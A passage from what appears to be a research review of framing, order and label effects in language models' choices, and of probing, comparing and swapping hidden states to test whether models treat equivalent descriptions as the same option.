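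The result suggests that reasoning models are good at the kind of arithmetic that would reveal an equivalence. It is less clear whether they would use it in the disease problem. A model can choose between Ge and colleagues' gambles by calculating expected payoffs, but both programmes in the disease problem save 200 people on average, so a model could do the arithmetic correctly and still choose based on the wording.

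Advice about an operation is similar, since a 60 percent chance of success doesn't determine whether someone should have it. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-5 changed its recommendation between gain and loss wording in 33.4 percent of cases, about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stating the chances of both success and failure reduced changed choices from 34.2 to 6.7 percent, about the level of noise. But it also made the gain and loss prompts almost identical, so the models no longer had to recognise that the options were equivalent. The other remedy told the models to identify both probabilities themselves and base their advice on them. This is a better test of whether working out the equivalence helps, and it reduced changed choices only to 22.8 percent.

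Hwang and colleagues found that asking their models to reason first increased the flip rate, though these were small models with at most 150 tokens to reason in.

### Framing errors where there is a right answer

In the experiments above, a model might change its choice because the wording changes what it values. That doesn't explain why a model would change its answer to an arithmetic problem. *More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) presents MathComp, a benchmark of 300 problems that each describe two people doing something measurable, such as spending money or cleaning. The model has to say whether the second person's total is less than, more than or equal to the first person's. Each problem comes in 14 versions. Some are neutral, some ask a question containing "more", "less" or "equal", and others add a remark containing one of these words, at the beginning or end of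 the prompt.

Shafiei and colleagues measured errors in each direction. For an answer such as "less", the directional error rate is

(problems where the model wrongly answers "less") / (problems where "less" is wrong).

These are the rates for GPT-4o-mini when the cue came at the end of the prompt and the model had to answer in one word.

| Version | Wrongly answers "less" | Wrongly answers "more" |
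|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 27.1% | 69.5% |
| Question with "more" | 16.0% | 81.7% |
| Question with "less" | 82.9% | 13.2% |
| Remark with "more" | 3.9% | 95.8% |
| Remark with "less" | 98.3% | 0.5% |

The remarks are a less clean test than the questions because they add a statement that a model could treat as evidence, such as that Person A often spends more.

Some of these errors may come from putting the wrong label on a correct calculation. Shafiei and colleagues found that when models had to give their reasoning in a fixed format, they often solved the problem but then used the question's wording in their answer. For example, a model might correctly answer that Person A spends less, when the right label for Person B is "more".

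This can't explain all of GPT-4o-mini's errors, because two equal totals are equal whichever person comes first. "Less" was the wrong answer to 181 problems, of which 94 had equal totals and 87 did not. When the question contained "less", the model gave that answer to 150 of the 181, so it gave it to at least 150 − 87 = 63 of the equal ones. By the same reasoning, when the question contained "more", it answered "more" to at least 55 of the equal ones. The model therefore gave both answers for at least 63 + 55 − 94 = 24 pairs of equal totals. Neither answer may reflect a belief, since the word in the question could have made the model more likely to choose the matching label.

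Reasoning helped much more here than with advice. When models could reason freely before answering, most directional error rates fell below 30 percent.

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) reports similar errors on a newer benchmark of questions about law, finance and medicine. In multiple-choice questions where only the phrasing varied, Mistral 7B was right 87.9 percent of the time when the question named the correct answer, but 27.5 percent when it named a wrong one. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy changed much less, from 67.3 to 61.0 percent.

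None of the nine models that Kim and colleagues tested answered every yes-or-no version of any case correctly. Even an accurate model would probably fail this test, because each case had more than 54 versions. A model that answered each version correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get 54 versions all right only about 6 percent of the time. The models' average accuracy was much lower, at 52 to 61 percent. Kim and colleagues therefore compared the results with what independent errors would produce, and found that the mistakes were concentrated in particular cases.

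## Reordering and relabelling the options

Swapping the order of two options, or calling them 1 and 2 instead of A and B, leaves the wording of their descriptions unchanged, whereas even a paraphrase that keeps the framing gives a model new words to interpret. If a model picks the sure programme when it is option A and rejects it when it is option B, there is little reason to think it failed to identify the programme. It may just favour the letter A, or whichever option comes first. A tendency to favour a word, label, position or type of verdict regardless of content is called response-form bias.

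Order can also affect how a model interprets the options, because the model processes the second in the context of the first. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that people's moral judgements also shift with the order of the scenarios. *Maya a1* (2026) avoids this problem by giving a decision model called Laya identical options. If a model scores one of two identical options higher, the difference must come from the option's position or label.

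### Separating labels from positions

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that reordering multiple-choice options changes models' answers. *GYROval* (2026) cites early work by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka in which reordering lowered performance by 13 to 75 percent.

Option A usually comes first, so a model that favours it may be responding to the letter or to the position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) moves the correct answer from A to D while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, so the answer's letter and position change together. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) separates the two effects by reversing the options' index numbers, and attributes the bias mainly to position. But Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive even to relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)"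 and "(B)".

The direction of a model's position bias can depend on the answer format. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5 mini favored the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view openly, but the last-listed one by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. Researchers therefore can't measure the bias in one format and subtract the same amount in every other.

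These effects can be strong enough to change a decision. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, the decision model Jev chose between two equally costly programmes, one that eliminated a single risk and one that reduced total harm more. It picked the larger reduction in 99.6 percent of runs when that programme was listed second, and in 65.6 percent when it was listed first.

### Stance and bias

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, designed tests that separate several of these pulls from the model's view of the options. The tests use 20 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save others, each with one option that follows cost-benefit reasoning and one that follows a moral rule. Huang collected 1.35 million responses, each in a new conversation, from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, which differ in how much the model reasons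 before answering. The main results cover 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the other two.

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it approves of an option and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposes it. Answering yes to the first question or no to the second endorses the option. Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model endorses the option when this takes a yes, and *p*₋ the probability when it takes a no. Huang defines

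stance: *z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1,

bias: *b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋.

If *p*₊ = 0.9 and *p*₋ = 0.4, the model answers "yes" 90 percent of the time when asked whether it approves of the option and 60 percent of the time when asked whether it opposes it. Its stance is 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3 and its bias is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. On average it endorses the option 65 percent of the time, so it leans in favour. The bias toward "yes" raises this rate by 25 points when "yes" means endorsing the option and lowers it by 25 points when "no" does.

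The same formulas work for position. For Jev's choice between programmes, *p*₊ is 0.656 when the larger reduction is listed first, and *p*₋ is 0.996 when it is listed second. This gives a stance of 0.65 in favour of the larger reduction and a bias of −0.34, a pull toward the option listed last.

### Splitting the word from its position

A yes-or-no prompt usually prints "yes" before "no", so a model that keeps answering no may favour the word or the second position. Huang crossed the two questions with both printed orders. The word's pull is the average of *b* over the two orders, because the position's pull changes sign when the order changes. The position's pull is half the difference:

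word = ½(*b*(yes first) + *b*(no first)),

position = ½(*b*(yes first) − *b*(no first)).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest contrast, −0.91 with "yes" first, so it answered "no" at least 91 percent of the time both when asked whether it approved and when asked whether it opposed. The contrast splits into −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position.

| Printed order | Pull from the word | Pull from the position | Total |
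|---|---|---|---|
| "yes or no" | −0.696 | −0.212 | −0.908 |
| "no or yes" | −0.696 | +0.212 | −0.484 |

Negative numbers indicate a bias toward "no". The model is biased toward both the word "no" and whichever word comes last, so the two biases add up in the first row and partly cancel in the second.

The exact split between the effects of word and position is uncertain. Only 736 of the 1,728 planned sets of four matching prompts produced four readable answers, and the share of readable answers ranged from 56 to 99 percent depending on the question and printed order. The split also depends on how the questions are worded. When Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with two fully rewritten questions, the total hardly changed, at −0.96, but the part due to the word grew to −0.85 and the part due to position shrank to −0.11.

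It is also possible to neither approve nor oppose something, so a model that answers "no" to both questions might be neutral. Huang argues against this reading of Sonnet 4.5's answers, partly because the pull toward "no" shrinks when arbitrary labels replace "yes" and "no", whereas neutrality should not depend on the labels.

### A pull toward the affirmative

A model may favour "yes" because it prefers the word or because it prefers the affirmative verdict, and changing the printed order can't separate these preferences. Huang therefore used neutral labels, with instructions such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and reversed this code in half of the prompts. The experiment combined both codes with both questions and both printed orders, making eight versions. Averaging over all eight cancels any preference for a letter or position, leaving a preference for giving the affirmative verdict.

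For GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning, the ordinary yes-or-no contrast was only −0.08, with a 95 percent interval that included zero. When the options were labelled A and B, its bias toward the affirmative was +0.42, the largest of any configuration. The percentages below are derived from Huang's average stances and biases.

| Answer format | Says it approves | Says it opposes | Stance | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
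| Yes or no, both orders | 41% | 56% | −0.16 | −0.03 |
| A or B, all versions | 57% | 85% | −0.28 | +0.42 |

If a model treats approving and opposing as opposites, the two percentages in a row should add up to 100. They add up to 97 in the first row and 142 in the second. An audit using only yes-or-no questions would have rated Luna among the least biased models.

Huang interprets this as a pull that the yes-or-no test hides. If the pulls simply added up, Luna would have to lean away from the word "yes" by about 0.45 to cancel the affirmative pull. But when the labels were "I do" and "I do not", Luna leaned toward "I do" by 0.29. So the affirmative pull may arise only when the model must translate its verdict into a code.

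The pull also depends on the question. It appeared with other labels, including 1 and 2 (+0.38), but it fell from +0.42 to +0.13 on the fully rewritten questions, and the interval included zero. The +0.42 therefore describes Luna's answers to one kind of question rather than a fixed trait of the model.

Reasoning reduced some pulls and increased others. Sonnet 4.5's contrast shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 when it could reason first, and Luna's affirmative pull fell to +0.22 at high reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 mini's yes-or-no contrast rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort.

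Yes-or-no equivalence checks have the same weakness, so besides using near-miss pairs, researchers can ask whether the descriptions present different options.

### Measuring the stance without a yes or no

To test whether the models had a stable view behind these answers, Huang had them rate how acceptable each option was on numerical scales, using 24 combinations of scale, wording, direction and option. Huang converted the ratings to a range from 0 to 1, then subtracted the rule-following option's rating from the cost-benefit option's to get a graded stance, θ, between −1 and 1. For example, ratings of 0.7 for the cost-benefit option and 0.4 for the rule-following option give a θ of 0.3. In each configuration, θ typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent versions, while its range across the dilemmas was at least 1.35 out of a possible 2.

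In another test, the models described in their own words what they would do. Two other models, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, then classified each response as choosing the cost-benefit option, choosing the rule-following option, or making no clear choice. They agreed on 99.3 percent of the responses that both scored. In all 159 disagreements, one model classified the response as choosing an option and the other classified it as making no clear choice.

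This agreement shows only that the responses were easy to classify. Better evidence that they matched the models' other answers is that the free-text choices correlated with the graded stance across dilemmas, with a median correlation of 0.87 over the 21 configurations tested. The correlation was 0.84 for Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, even though it answered no to almost everything in the standard yes-or-no format. It was lowest for Luna, at 0.77. The yes-or-no stance *z*, which averages out the bias toward one word, also had a median correlation of 0.87 with the free-text choices.

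A high correlation means that the methods rank the dilemmas similarly, but they could still give different results for which option is better in a particular dilemma. Shifting every rating by 0.2 towards the cost-benefit option would not change the correlation. Still, these results would be hard to explain if the models had no stable evaluation of the options. *ABCD* (2026) also found that full-text answers, uniform labels and matching by meaning gave more stable scores than standard multiple-choice scoring.

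A model can therefore have a stable stance even when its answers are inconsistent. Sonnet 4.5's ratings and free-text choices distinguish between the dilemmas in similar ways, even though its yes-or-no answers, taken at face value, imply that it neither approves nor opposes most of the options. Much of the inconsistency comes from a tendency to answer "no" to both questions, which reflects neither what the model believes about the options nor how it values them. This tendency could still do harm, for example if a company used the model's yes-or-no answers to approve medical treatments.

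### Close choices and indifference

Response-form bias is strongest when a model's stance is close to neutral. Huang models this with

*p*₊ = σ((θ + *m*)/*s*) and *p*₋ = σ((θ − *m*)/*s*),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)), *m* is the strength of the pull and *s* is how gradually the model's answers change as θ changes. For the word pull in Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning, the estimates are *m* = −0.111 and *s* = 0.199. At θ = 0, the two probabilities are 36 and 64 percent, so *b* is −0.27. At θ = 0.6 they are 92 and 97 percent, so *b* is only −0.05. A low average bias may therefore just mean that the model had firm views on the test questions. Framing experiments often use close choices, such as two programmes that each save 200 people on average, where a pull of the same strength has more effect.

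*Utility Engineering* (2025) proposes that a model that always picks "A", whichever order the options appear in, is expressing indifference between them. In one example, GPT-4o always picked "A" in a choice involving a car, but consistently chose the car once the researchers lowered the amount offered in the other option. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, which the paper counts as indifference.

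One way to test this is to offer the model an answer that expresses indifference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds the answers "Equal" and "Depends" to moral dilemmas. If a model that always picks "A" switches to "Equal" when it is offered, indifference is a good explanation for the original choices. Huang found that 97.5 percent of free-text responses made a clear choice, but this is weaker evidence because the prompts could insist on a choice, with a typical one beginning "You must decide."

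Indifference also doesn't explain which way a model leans. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 was near a tie on all 18 dilemmas and GPT-5.4 mini on 17, by Huang's count, but Sonnet's word pull was −0.70 and GPT-5.4 mini's was +0.01. Even if indifference lets the word decide the answer, favouring "no" is not a preference for one of the options.

### Crossing framing with order

If a framing experiment always lists the sure programme first, position alone can't explain a framing gap, because any constant pull toward the first option is present under both wordings. But the pull can hide part of the gap, as Chandramouli and Gernand's information cards may have done. For example, if a model would choose the sure programme 62 percent of the time under gain wording and 38 percent under loss wording, a pull of 2 toward the first option on the logistic scale raises these figures to 92 and 82 percent. The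 gap shrinks from 24 points to about 10.

The Jev study avoids this by testing each wording in both orders. In its version of a standard framing problem, loss wording raised the probability of the risky option by 32.5 points when the sure option came first and 36.1 points when the risky option came first. These increases were similar, but Jev's choices under loss wording depended on the order. Jev picked the risky option in 15 of 250 runs when it came first and in none when it came second, so an experiment that always listed the risky option second would have found no framing reversals.

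To test whether a model recognises an option under two descriptions, researchers could combine both wordings with both orders and two ways of assigning labels, making eight versions. They could then calculate the framing gap for each of the four arrangements of order and labels, and again with free-text answers. If the gap appears only in some arrangements, or disappears in free text, the response format is at least part of the cause. A gap of similar size across all the arrangements and in free text would be much harder to explain as bias from the response format.

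## Comparing the model's internal representations of the two descriptions

Researchers can record a model's hidden states for each description without asking it for a verdict, which avoids distortions from the answer format. They then have to decide whether two long lists of numbers represent the same option. The usual measures can make the same option look like two different ones, or two different options look the same.

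### Recording and comparing hidden states

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on each description in a new conversation, with the same background and the same request.
2. Choose a token whose hidden state will stand for the whole description, or average over several tokens.
3. Choose a layer, or repeat the comparison at every layer.
4. Compare the two vectors with each other and with vectors from other descriptions.

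It is better to compare the hidden states at words that end both prompts, such as "The programme I choose is", than at words within the descriptions. At "400" in "400 people will die", the model hasn't yet reached "die", so the hidden state can't represent the number of survivors. The last word of each description is also a poor choice, because it is "die" in one and "saved" in the other.

These closing words should be a request for a choice rather than for the number of survivors, since a model may do the subtraction only when asked for that number.

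The most common measure is cosine similarity. For vectors *u* and *v*, it is

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u·v* / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite ways. A high value means little by itself. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from SONAR, a system that turns sentences into vectors. Two long sentences about grant funding that differed by only two words had a similarity of 0.96. When the only difference was that funding "may *not* be available", the similarity was 0.98.

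### Where paraphrases converge

A model's layers differ in how similarly they represent paraphrases. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied how DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, represents about 2,000 short sentences, including the paraphrases "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care".

Their measure compares neighbourhoods. For each original sentence, they found the most similar other original, then checked how close the paraphrases of those two sentences were, as a rank among all the paraphrases. They also did this in the other direction. With *N* sentences,

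similarity = 1 − (sum of ranks one way + sum of ranks the other way)/*N*².

If the two sets of vectors are unrelated, the average rank is about *N*/2, so each sum is about *N*²/2 and the similarity is about 0. If the nearest neighbours always match, the similarity is close to 1.

The similarity between paraphrases' representations was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it clearly fell again only at the last layer. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly reflect the words and their order, and that the network then combines these into a meaning the paraphrases share.

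This measure could miss an effect of framing because it doesn't change if every vector in one set shifts by the same amount in the same direction. Loss wording might shift every option's hidden state this way, towards something like "bad news". The similarity would stay high even if the shift changed the model's choices, so researchers who study framing should also directly measure the distance between the two descriptions' hidden states.

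Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, studied Serbian text written in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, where the words stay the same and only the spelling changes. The five Google Gemma models in the study split the two versions into entirely different tokens. Karne compared the models' hidden states using sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each hidden state from a few active "features" out of a large set, here 65,536. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, so two sentences that activate the same features probably have some content in common.

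The Jaccard similarity of two sentences' features is the number of features that both sentences activate divided by the number that at least one activates. The last column below converts this into the share of each sentence's features that the other also activates, assuming both activate the same number of features.

| Sentences compared | Jaccard similarity | Shared features |
|---|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in both alphabets | 0.58 | 73% |
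| Serbian sentence and its paraphrase in the other alphabet | 0.47 | 64% |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets | 0.28 | 44% |
| English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.53 | 69% |
| Unrelated English sentences | 0.25 | 40% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the similarity between the same sentence in the two alphabets rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while the similarity between unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. The similarity between a sentence and its paraphrase in the other alphabet hardly changed. Karne's tentative explanation is that larger models are better at ignoring the alphabet but also more sensitive to word choice.

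The study had only 30 sets of sentences, and its baseline of unrelated sentences was easy to beat. A paraphrase could score higher just because it shares a topic with the original. "200 of 600 people will be saved" and "400 of 600 people will be saved" also share a topic, but they describe different outcomes.

### Directions for wording and directions for meaning

Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, give a geometric account of how a model could represent both wording and meaning. In their account, the paraphrases of a sentence occupy a small region of the space of hidden states. Rewording the sentence moves its hidden state within this region, along what they call nuisance directions, while changing its meaning moves the hidden state out of the region along other directions. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are paraphrases and *x*₃ means something else, the hidden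 state of *x*₁ should be close to that of *x*₂ but not to that of *x*₃.

To find these directions, they built 1,400 groups of sentences, each with an original, 20 paraphrases and 20 versions with a different meaning. One original was "What is the official language of France?", and one of its altered versions asked for the national currency instead. For any direction *v*, they calculated

λ(*v*) = (variation along *v* when the meaning changes) / (variation along *v* when only the wording changes).

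A direction with λ = 9 varies nine times as much with meaning as with wording, so it is a good candidate for carrying meaning. The tests covered nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters. In the detailed Llama example, the separation was strongest in the middle and late layers. In the groups reported for all nine models, only 1 to 2 percent of the squared distance between groups with different meanings lay outside the directions identified as carrying meaning.

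The method needs careful checking because, with only ten paraphrases, most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions will show no variation under rewording. Dasgupta and colleagues used half of each group of paraphrases to find the directions and the other half to test them. They also found that the nuisance part, which varies with wording, still seems to carry some meaning, so the separation isn't complete.

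To apply this to framing, researchers could find the directions using ordinary paraphrases and near-miss pairs, then see where the difference between the gain and loss descriptions lies. They should leave the framing pairs out of the paraphrases, because including them would assume that any effect of loss wording is nuisance, which is what the test is meant to determine.

### When a different meaning looks more similar

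*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder comparison that is close to what a framing test needs. Each item has an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. In one item, the original describes people near a table with open pizza boxes, the paraphrase describes "individuals" close to the same table, and the distractor describes the boxes as closed.

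A layer succeeds on an item if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

*d*(original, paraphrase) < min{*d*(original, distractor), *d*(paraphrase, distractor)}.

Here *d* is the distance between the two vectors after scaling each to length 1. Since *d*² = 2 − 2cos, ranking pairs by distance is the same as ranking them by cosine similarity. If the three distances were in random order, a layer would succeed a third of the time.

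Shared words misled the comparison at every layer, though less in the later ones. This happened even in models trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings. Those models did almost perfectly when the distractor named a different person or place, but did poorly when it changed only an attribute or a relation, such as whether a motorcycle is parked inside or outside a building.

The failures were most common around the middle of the network, where Acevedo and colleagues found paraphrases to be most alike. The studies used different models, which may explain part of the disagreement, and Acevedo and colleagues did see a dip after the central peak in one of the Gemma models. But the tests also differ. In the same layer, a paraphrase can be closer to the original sentence than thousands of unrelated sentences are, but farther from it than a near miss is, and the comparison with the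 near miss is the relevant one for framed options.

Framed options often differ by a number, which may make similarity scores even less reliable. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tested models that turn text into vectors for search and comparison. Only five of them produced similarities between numbers that tracked how close the numbers were better than they tracked shared characters and shared tokens. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found that putting a number in a sentence tends to weaken the numerical signal further. "200" and "400" differ by one character, so a general similarity score may barely reflect the difference of 200 survivors.

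### Whether a probe survives rewording

A probe can measure one property separately from the rest. In a probe transfer test, researchers train the probe on one kind of wording and test it on another without retraining. They often score it by AUC, which for a truth probe is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 means perfect separation.

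Transfer between wordings can fail badly. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a direction that separated honest from dishonest answers with an AUC of at least 0.9997 in five models. When the researchers paraphrased the questions by replacing only some of the words, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found much less fragility in a similar task. In Qwen2-7B, the representations of correct and incorrect answers differed about 17 times as much as those of different versions of the same answer, and rewording reduced the probe's performance by only 7.2 percent. But the rewording only added an opening such as "To be precise" to an otherwise unchanged answer. Describing an option by deaths instead of survivors is a bigger change than either study made, so there is little reason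 to expect a probe to transfer easily between the two descriptions.

A probe may fail to transfer because the new hidden states no longer contain the information, or because they contain it in a different form. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by training a new probe on every altered set of statements. If the new probe also does badly, the old probe's failure isn't just due to its using the wrong direction.

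They tested ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma families on four sets of true and false statements or answers. They altered the text with typos, stray punctuation, the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negation, and translation into French and Spanish. Two of their methods were probes on the last token's hidden state, one linear and one a small neural network. For the third, P(True), they asked the model whether the statement was correct and used the probabilities of its two possible answers.

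For each model, they plotted AUC against perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, and fitted a line. A negative slope means true and false statements become harder to separate as perplexity rises. These are the slopes for simple statements about topics such as cities and animals.

| Model | Neural network probe | Linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
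| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

The slope of the neural network probe for Llama 3.1 8B was −1.76 on MMLU, a harder set of exam questions, and about as steep when Haller and colleagues kept only questions the model had answered correctly. A correct answer to one version is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the fact robustly.

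The slopes are hard to compare between models. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but one is −5.30, and an ordinary standardised slope with a single predictor can't go below −1. If the slopes depend on each model's own range of perplexity, a large model with low perplexity on most text could get a steeper slope for the same drop in AUC. Not every model showed degradation. On MMLU, the neural network probe's slopes for both Gemma models were slightly positive, though no more than about one standard error from zero.

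The probes might also have done better on the altered statements with a different layer, since Haller and colleagues chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. They didn't test natural paraphrases, because these are hard to generate automatically while preserving the meaning. Their results are good evidence that odd-looking text can disrupt a model's representation of truth, but weaker evidence about how models represent two fluent descriptions of the same option.

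### What negation shows about retraining

Unlike the other alterations, negation reverses a statement's truth value. "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false, so Haller and colleagues had to reverse the labels too. Negating the statements left the AUC of both probes unchanged. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that probes trained on ordinary statements fail on negated ones. Haller and colleagues conclude that this failure came from the trained probes and that the underlying representations are robust to negation.

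This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Suppose a hidden state encodes that Paris and France belong together but doesn't encode the word "not". A new probe trained only on negated statements can learn to label a matching city and country "false". It will separate true from false statements as well as before, even though the hidden states don't distinguish a negated statement from the original.

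Retraining the probe can hide a failure in the disease problem in the same way. If a hidden state represents 600 people at risk and 400 deaths as separate quantities, a linear probe trained on loss descriptions can learn to subtract the deaths from the total and predict 200 survivors, even if the model never computed that number. Researchers therefore need results from both a retrained probe, which tests whether the number of survivors can be recovered from the hidden state, and a transferred probe, which tests whether the model represents that number in the same form under both wordings.

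| Probe trained on gain wording, tested on loss wording | Probe trained and tested on loss wording | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts survivors | Predicts survivors | Both wordings lead to a shared representation of survivors |
| Fails | Predicts survivors | The information is present in another form, or the probe does the subtraction |
| Fails | Fails | The probe finds no usable information about survivors at this token and layer |

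If a transferred probe predicts 400 survivors from "400 of 600 will die", it is probably decoding the printed number rather than the number of survivors.

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) uses a suitable kind of probe, a linear regression that predicts the logarithm of a number from the hidden state at the number's last token. To study framing, researchers would have to train the probe on the number of survivors and apply it after the description ends, since that number isn't determined until then.

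### Three descriptions of two outcomes

An invented example shows how these measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a hidden state consisted of three numbers: the printed number of people in hundreds, the wording (3 for gain and −3 for loss), and the number of survivors in hundreds. Assume that everyone is either saved or dies and all the numbers are exact.

| Description | Printed number | Wording | Survivors |
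|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 600 will be saved | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 400 of 600 will die | 4 | −3 | 2 |
| 400 of 600 will be saved | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The cosine similarity between the two descriptions of the same outcome is (8 − 9 + 4)/√(17 × 29) ≈ 0.14. Between the two "saved" descriptions, which describe different outcomes, it is (8 + 9 + 8)/√(17 × 41) ≈ 0.95. Judged by overall similarity, this model confuses the option with a similar but different one and fails to match it with its own redescription. Yet it represents the number of survivors perfectly on one dimension, where the distance is 0 between the first two descriptions and 2 between the first and the third.

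So the first two descriptions don't have to be closer overall for a model to treat them as the same option. They have to be closer on the dimensions that matter for the choice. If *s* is the part of the hidden state that the choice depends on, the condition is

|*s*(200 saved) − *s*(400 die)| < |*s*(200 saved) − *s*(400 saved)|.

This is a minimum, because a model could satisfy it and still represent the first two descriptions differently enough to choose differently.

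Adding "200 of 600 will die" improves the design because "200 of 600 will be saved" then shares only its outcome with "400 of 600 will die", only its verb with "400 of 600 will be saved", and only its printed number with "200 of 600 will die". The sentence it most resembles at a given layer shows which of these three features that layer mainly reflects. Researchers should repeat this comparison with many totals and topics.

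Very high similarity doesn't prove that the model represents two descriptions identically. Suppose their vectors are (100, 1) and (100, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.9998. If the model picks the sure programme when the second number is positive and the other programme when it is negative, it will choose differently for the two descriptions. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed mathematically that two simple linear networks can have similar representations and compute different things, or compute the same thing with different representations.

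A probe that can tell gain wording from loss wording also doesn't prove that the model treats them as different options. In the invented example, such a probe would be right every time, because the wording has its own dimension. Real models also encode both wording and meaning. At the best layers of DeepSeek-V3, Acevedo and colleagues identified a sentence's grammatical pattern 85 percent of the time, and its correct paraphrase was among the three most similar candidates equally often.

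The researchers could also weaken one signal while leaving the other mostly intact. They averaged the hidden states of a sentence's translations into six languages and removed that component from the original sentence's hidden state. This reduced success at finding the paraphrase from 85 to 66 percent but didn't affect grammar identification. Removing a component for grammar cut grammar identification to 10 percent, while success at finding the paraphrase rose slightly, to 90 percent. A model could similarly represent "saved" and "die" as different words while representing the 200 survivors the same way in both descriptions. To find out whether the difference in wording then affects the model's choice, researchers have to alter the hidden states.

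## Altering internal representations to see what drives the choice

Researchers can change a hidden state while a model is running and see whether the model's choice changes. They can replace the state with one from another run (activation substitution) or add a chosen vector to it (steering). Unlike a probe, either method can show that part of a hidden state affects the choice, but working out what that part represents takes further experiments.

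### Exchanging states between two versions of a question

In activation substitution, researchers run the model on one prompt, the donor, and save the hidden state at a chosen token and layer. They then run it on a second prompt, the recipient, and overwrite the matching hidden state with the saved one. The later layers compute from the replacement as usual, so any difference from the recipient's normal output comes from the swap. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the general form, an interchange intervention, as running a system on one input while fixing some of its variables at the values they would have had for another.

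Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StateSwap*, used this method on multiple-choice questions. One prompt tells the model to reason step by step and pick out the correct options, and the other tells it to pick out the wrong ones. Each question has one right answer out of four, so both prompts have the same answer key. The experiment covered 4,607 questions from 17 subjects in the exam benchmark MMLU (MMLU-17) and 1,015 Chinese medical questions (MedQA-CH), with the open models Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B. It had four steps:

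1. Add a new token, named STATE, to the end of both prompts. The models never saw this token in training, but its hidden state can gather information from the text before it. Padding the shorter instruction puts the token at the same position in both prompts.
2. Choose the layers. Using 50 separate questions, Gao and colleagues measured how much the token's hidden state differed between the two kinds of prompt. They kept the layers that scored at least 80 percent of the maximum, which were layers 11 to 20 in Qwen and 21 to 40 in GLM.
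3. Run both prompts and save the token's hidden states at those layers.
4. Run each prompt again with the other prompt's saved states in place of its own, and let the model write its answer.

The models always produced the highest-scoring token, so sampling noise can't explain the changes. Each cell below gives the percentage before and after the swap.

| Model and questions | Accuracy when asked for correct options | Accuracy when asked for wrong options | Overlap |
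|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU-17 | 65.52 → 66.53 | 65.38 → 66.31 | 75.46 → 76.63 |
| Qwen, MedQA-CH | 77.12 → 80.26 | 74.36 → 77.45 | 78.10 → 81.58 |
| GLM, MMLU-17 | 66.47 → 69.21 | 68.74 → 72.36 | 72.96 → 78.21 |
| GLM, MedQA-CH | 75.91 → 76.82 | 73.54 → 77.92 | 78.67 → 82.48 |

Overlap is the number of questions the model got right under both prompts, divided by the number it got right under at least one. Giving the same wrong answer under both prompts therefore does not raise the overlap, even though the model is being consistent.

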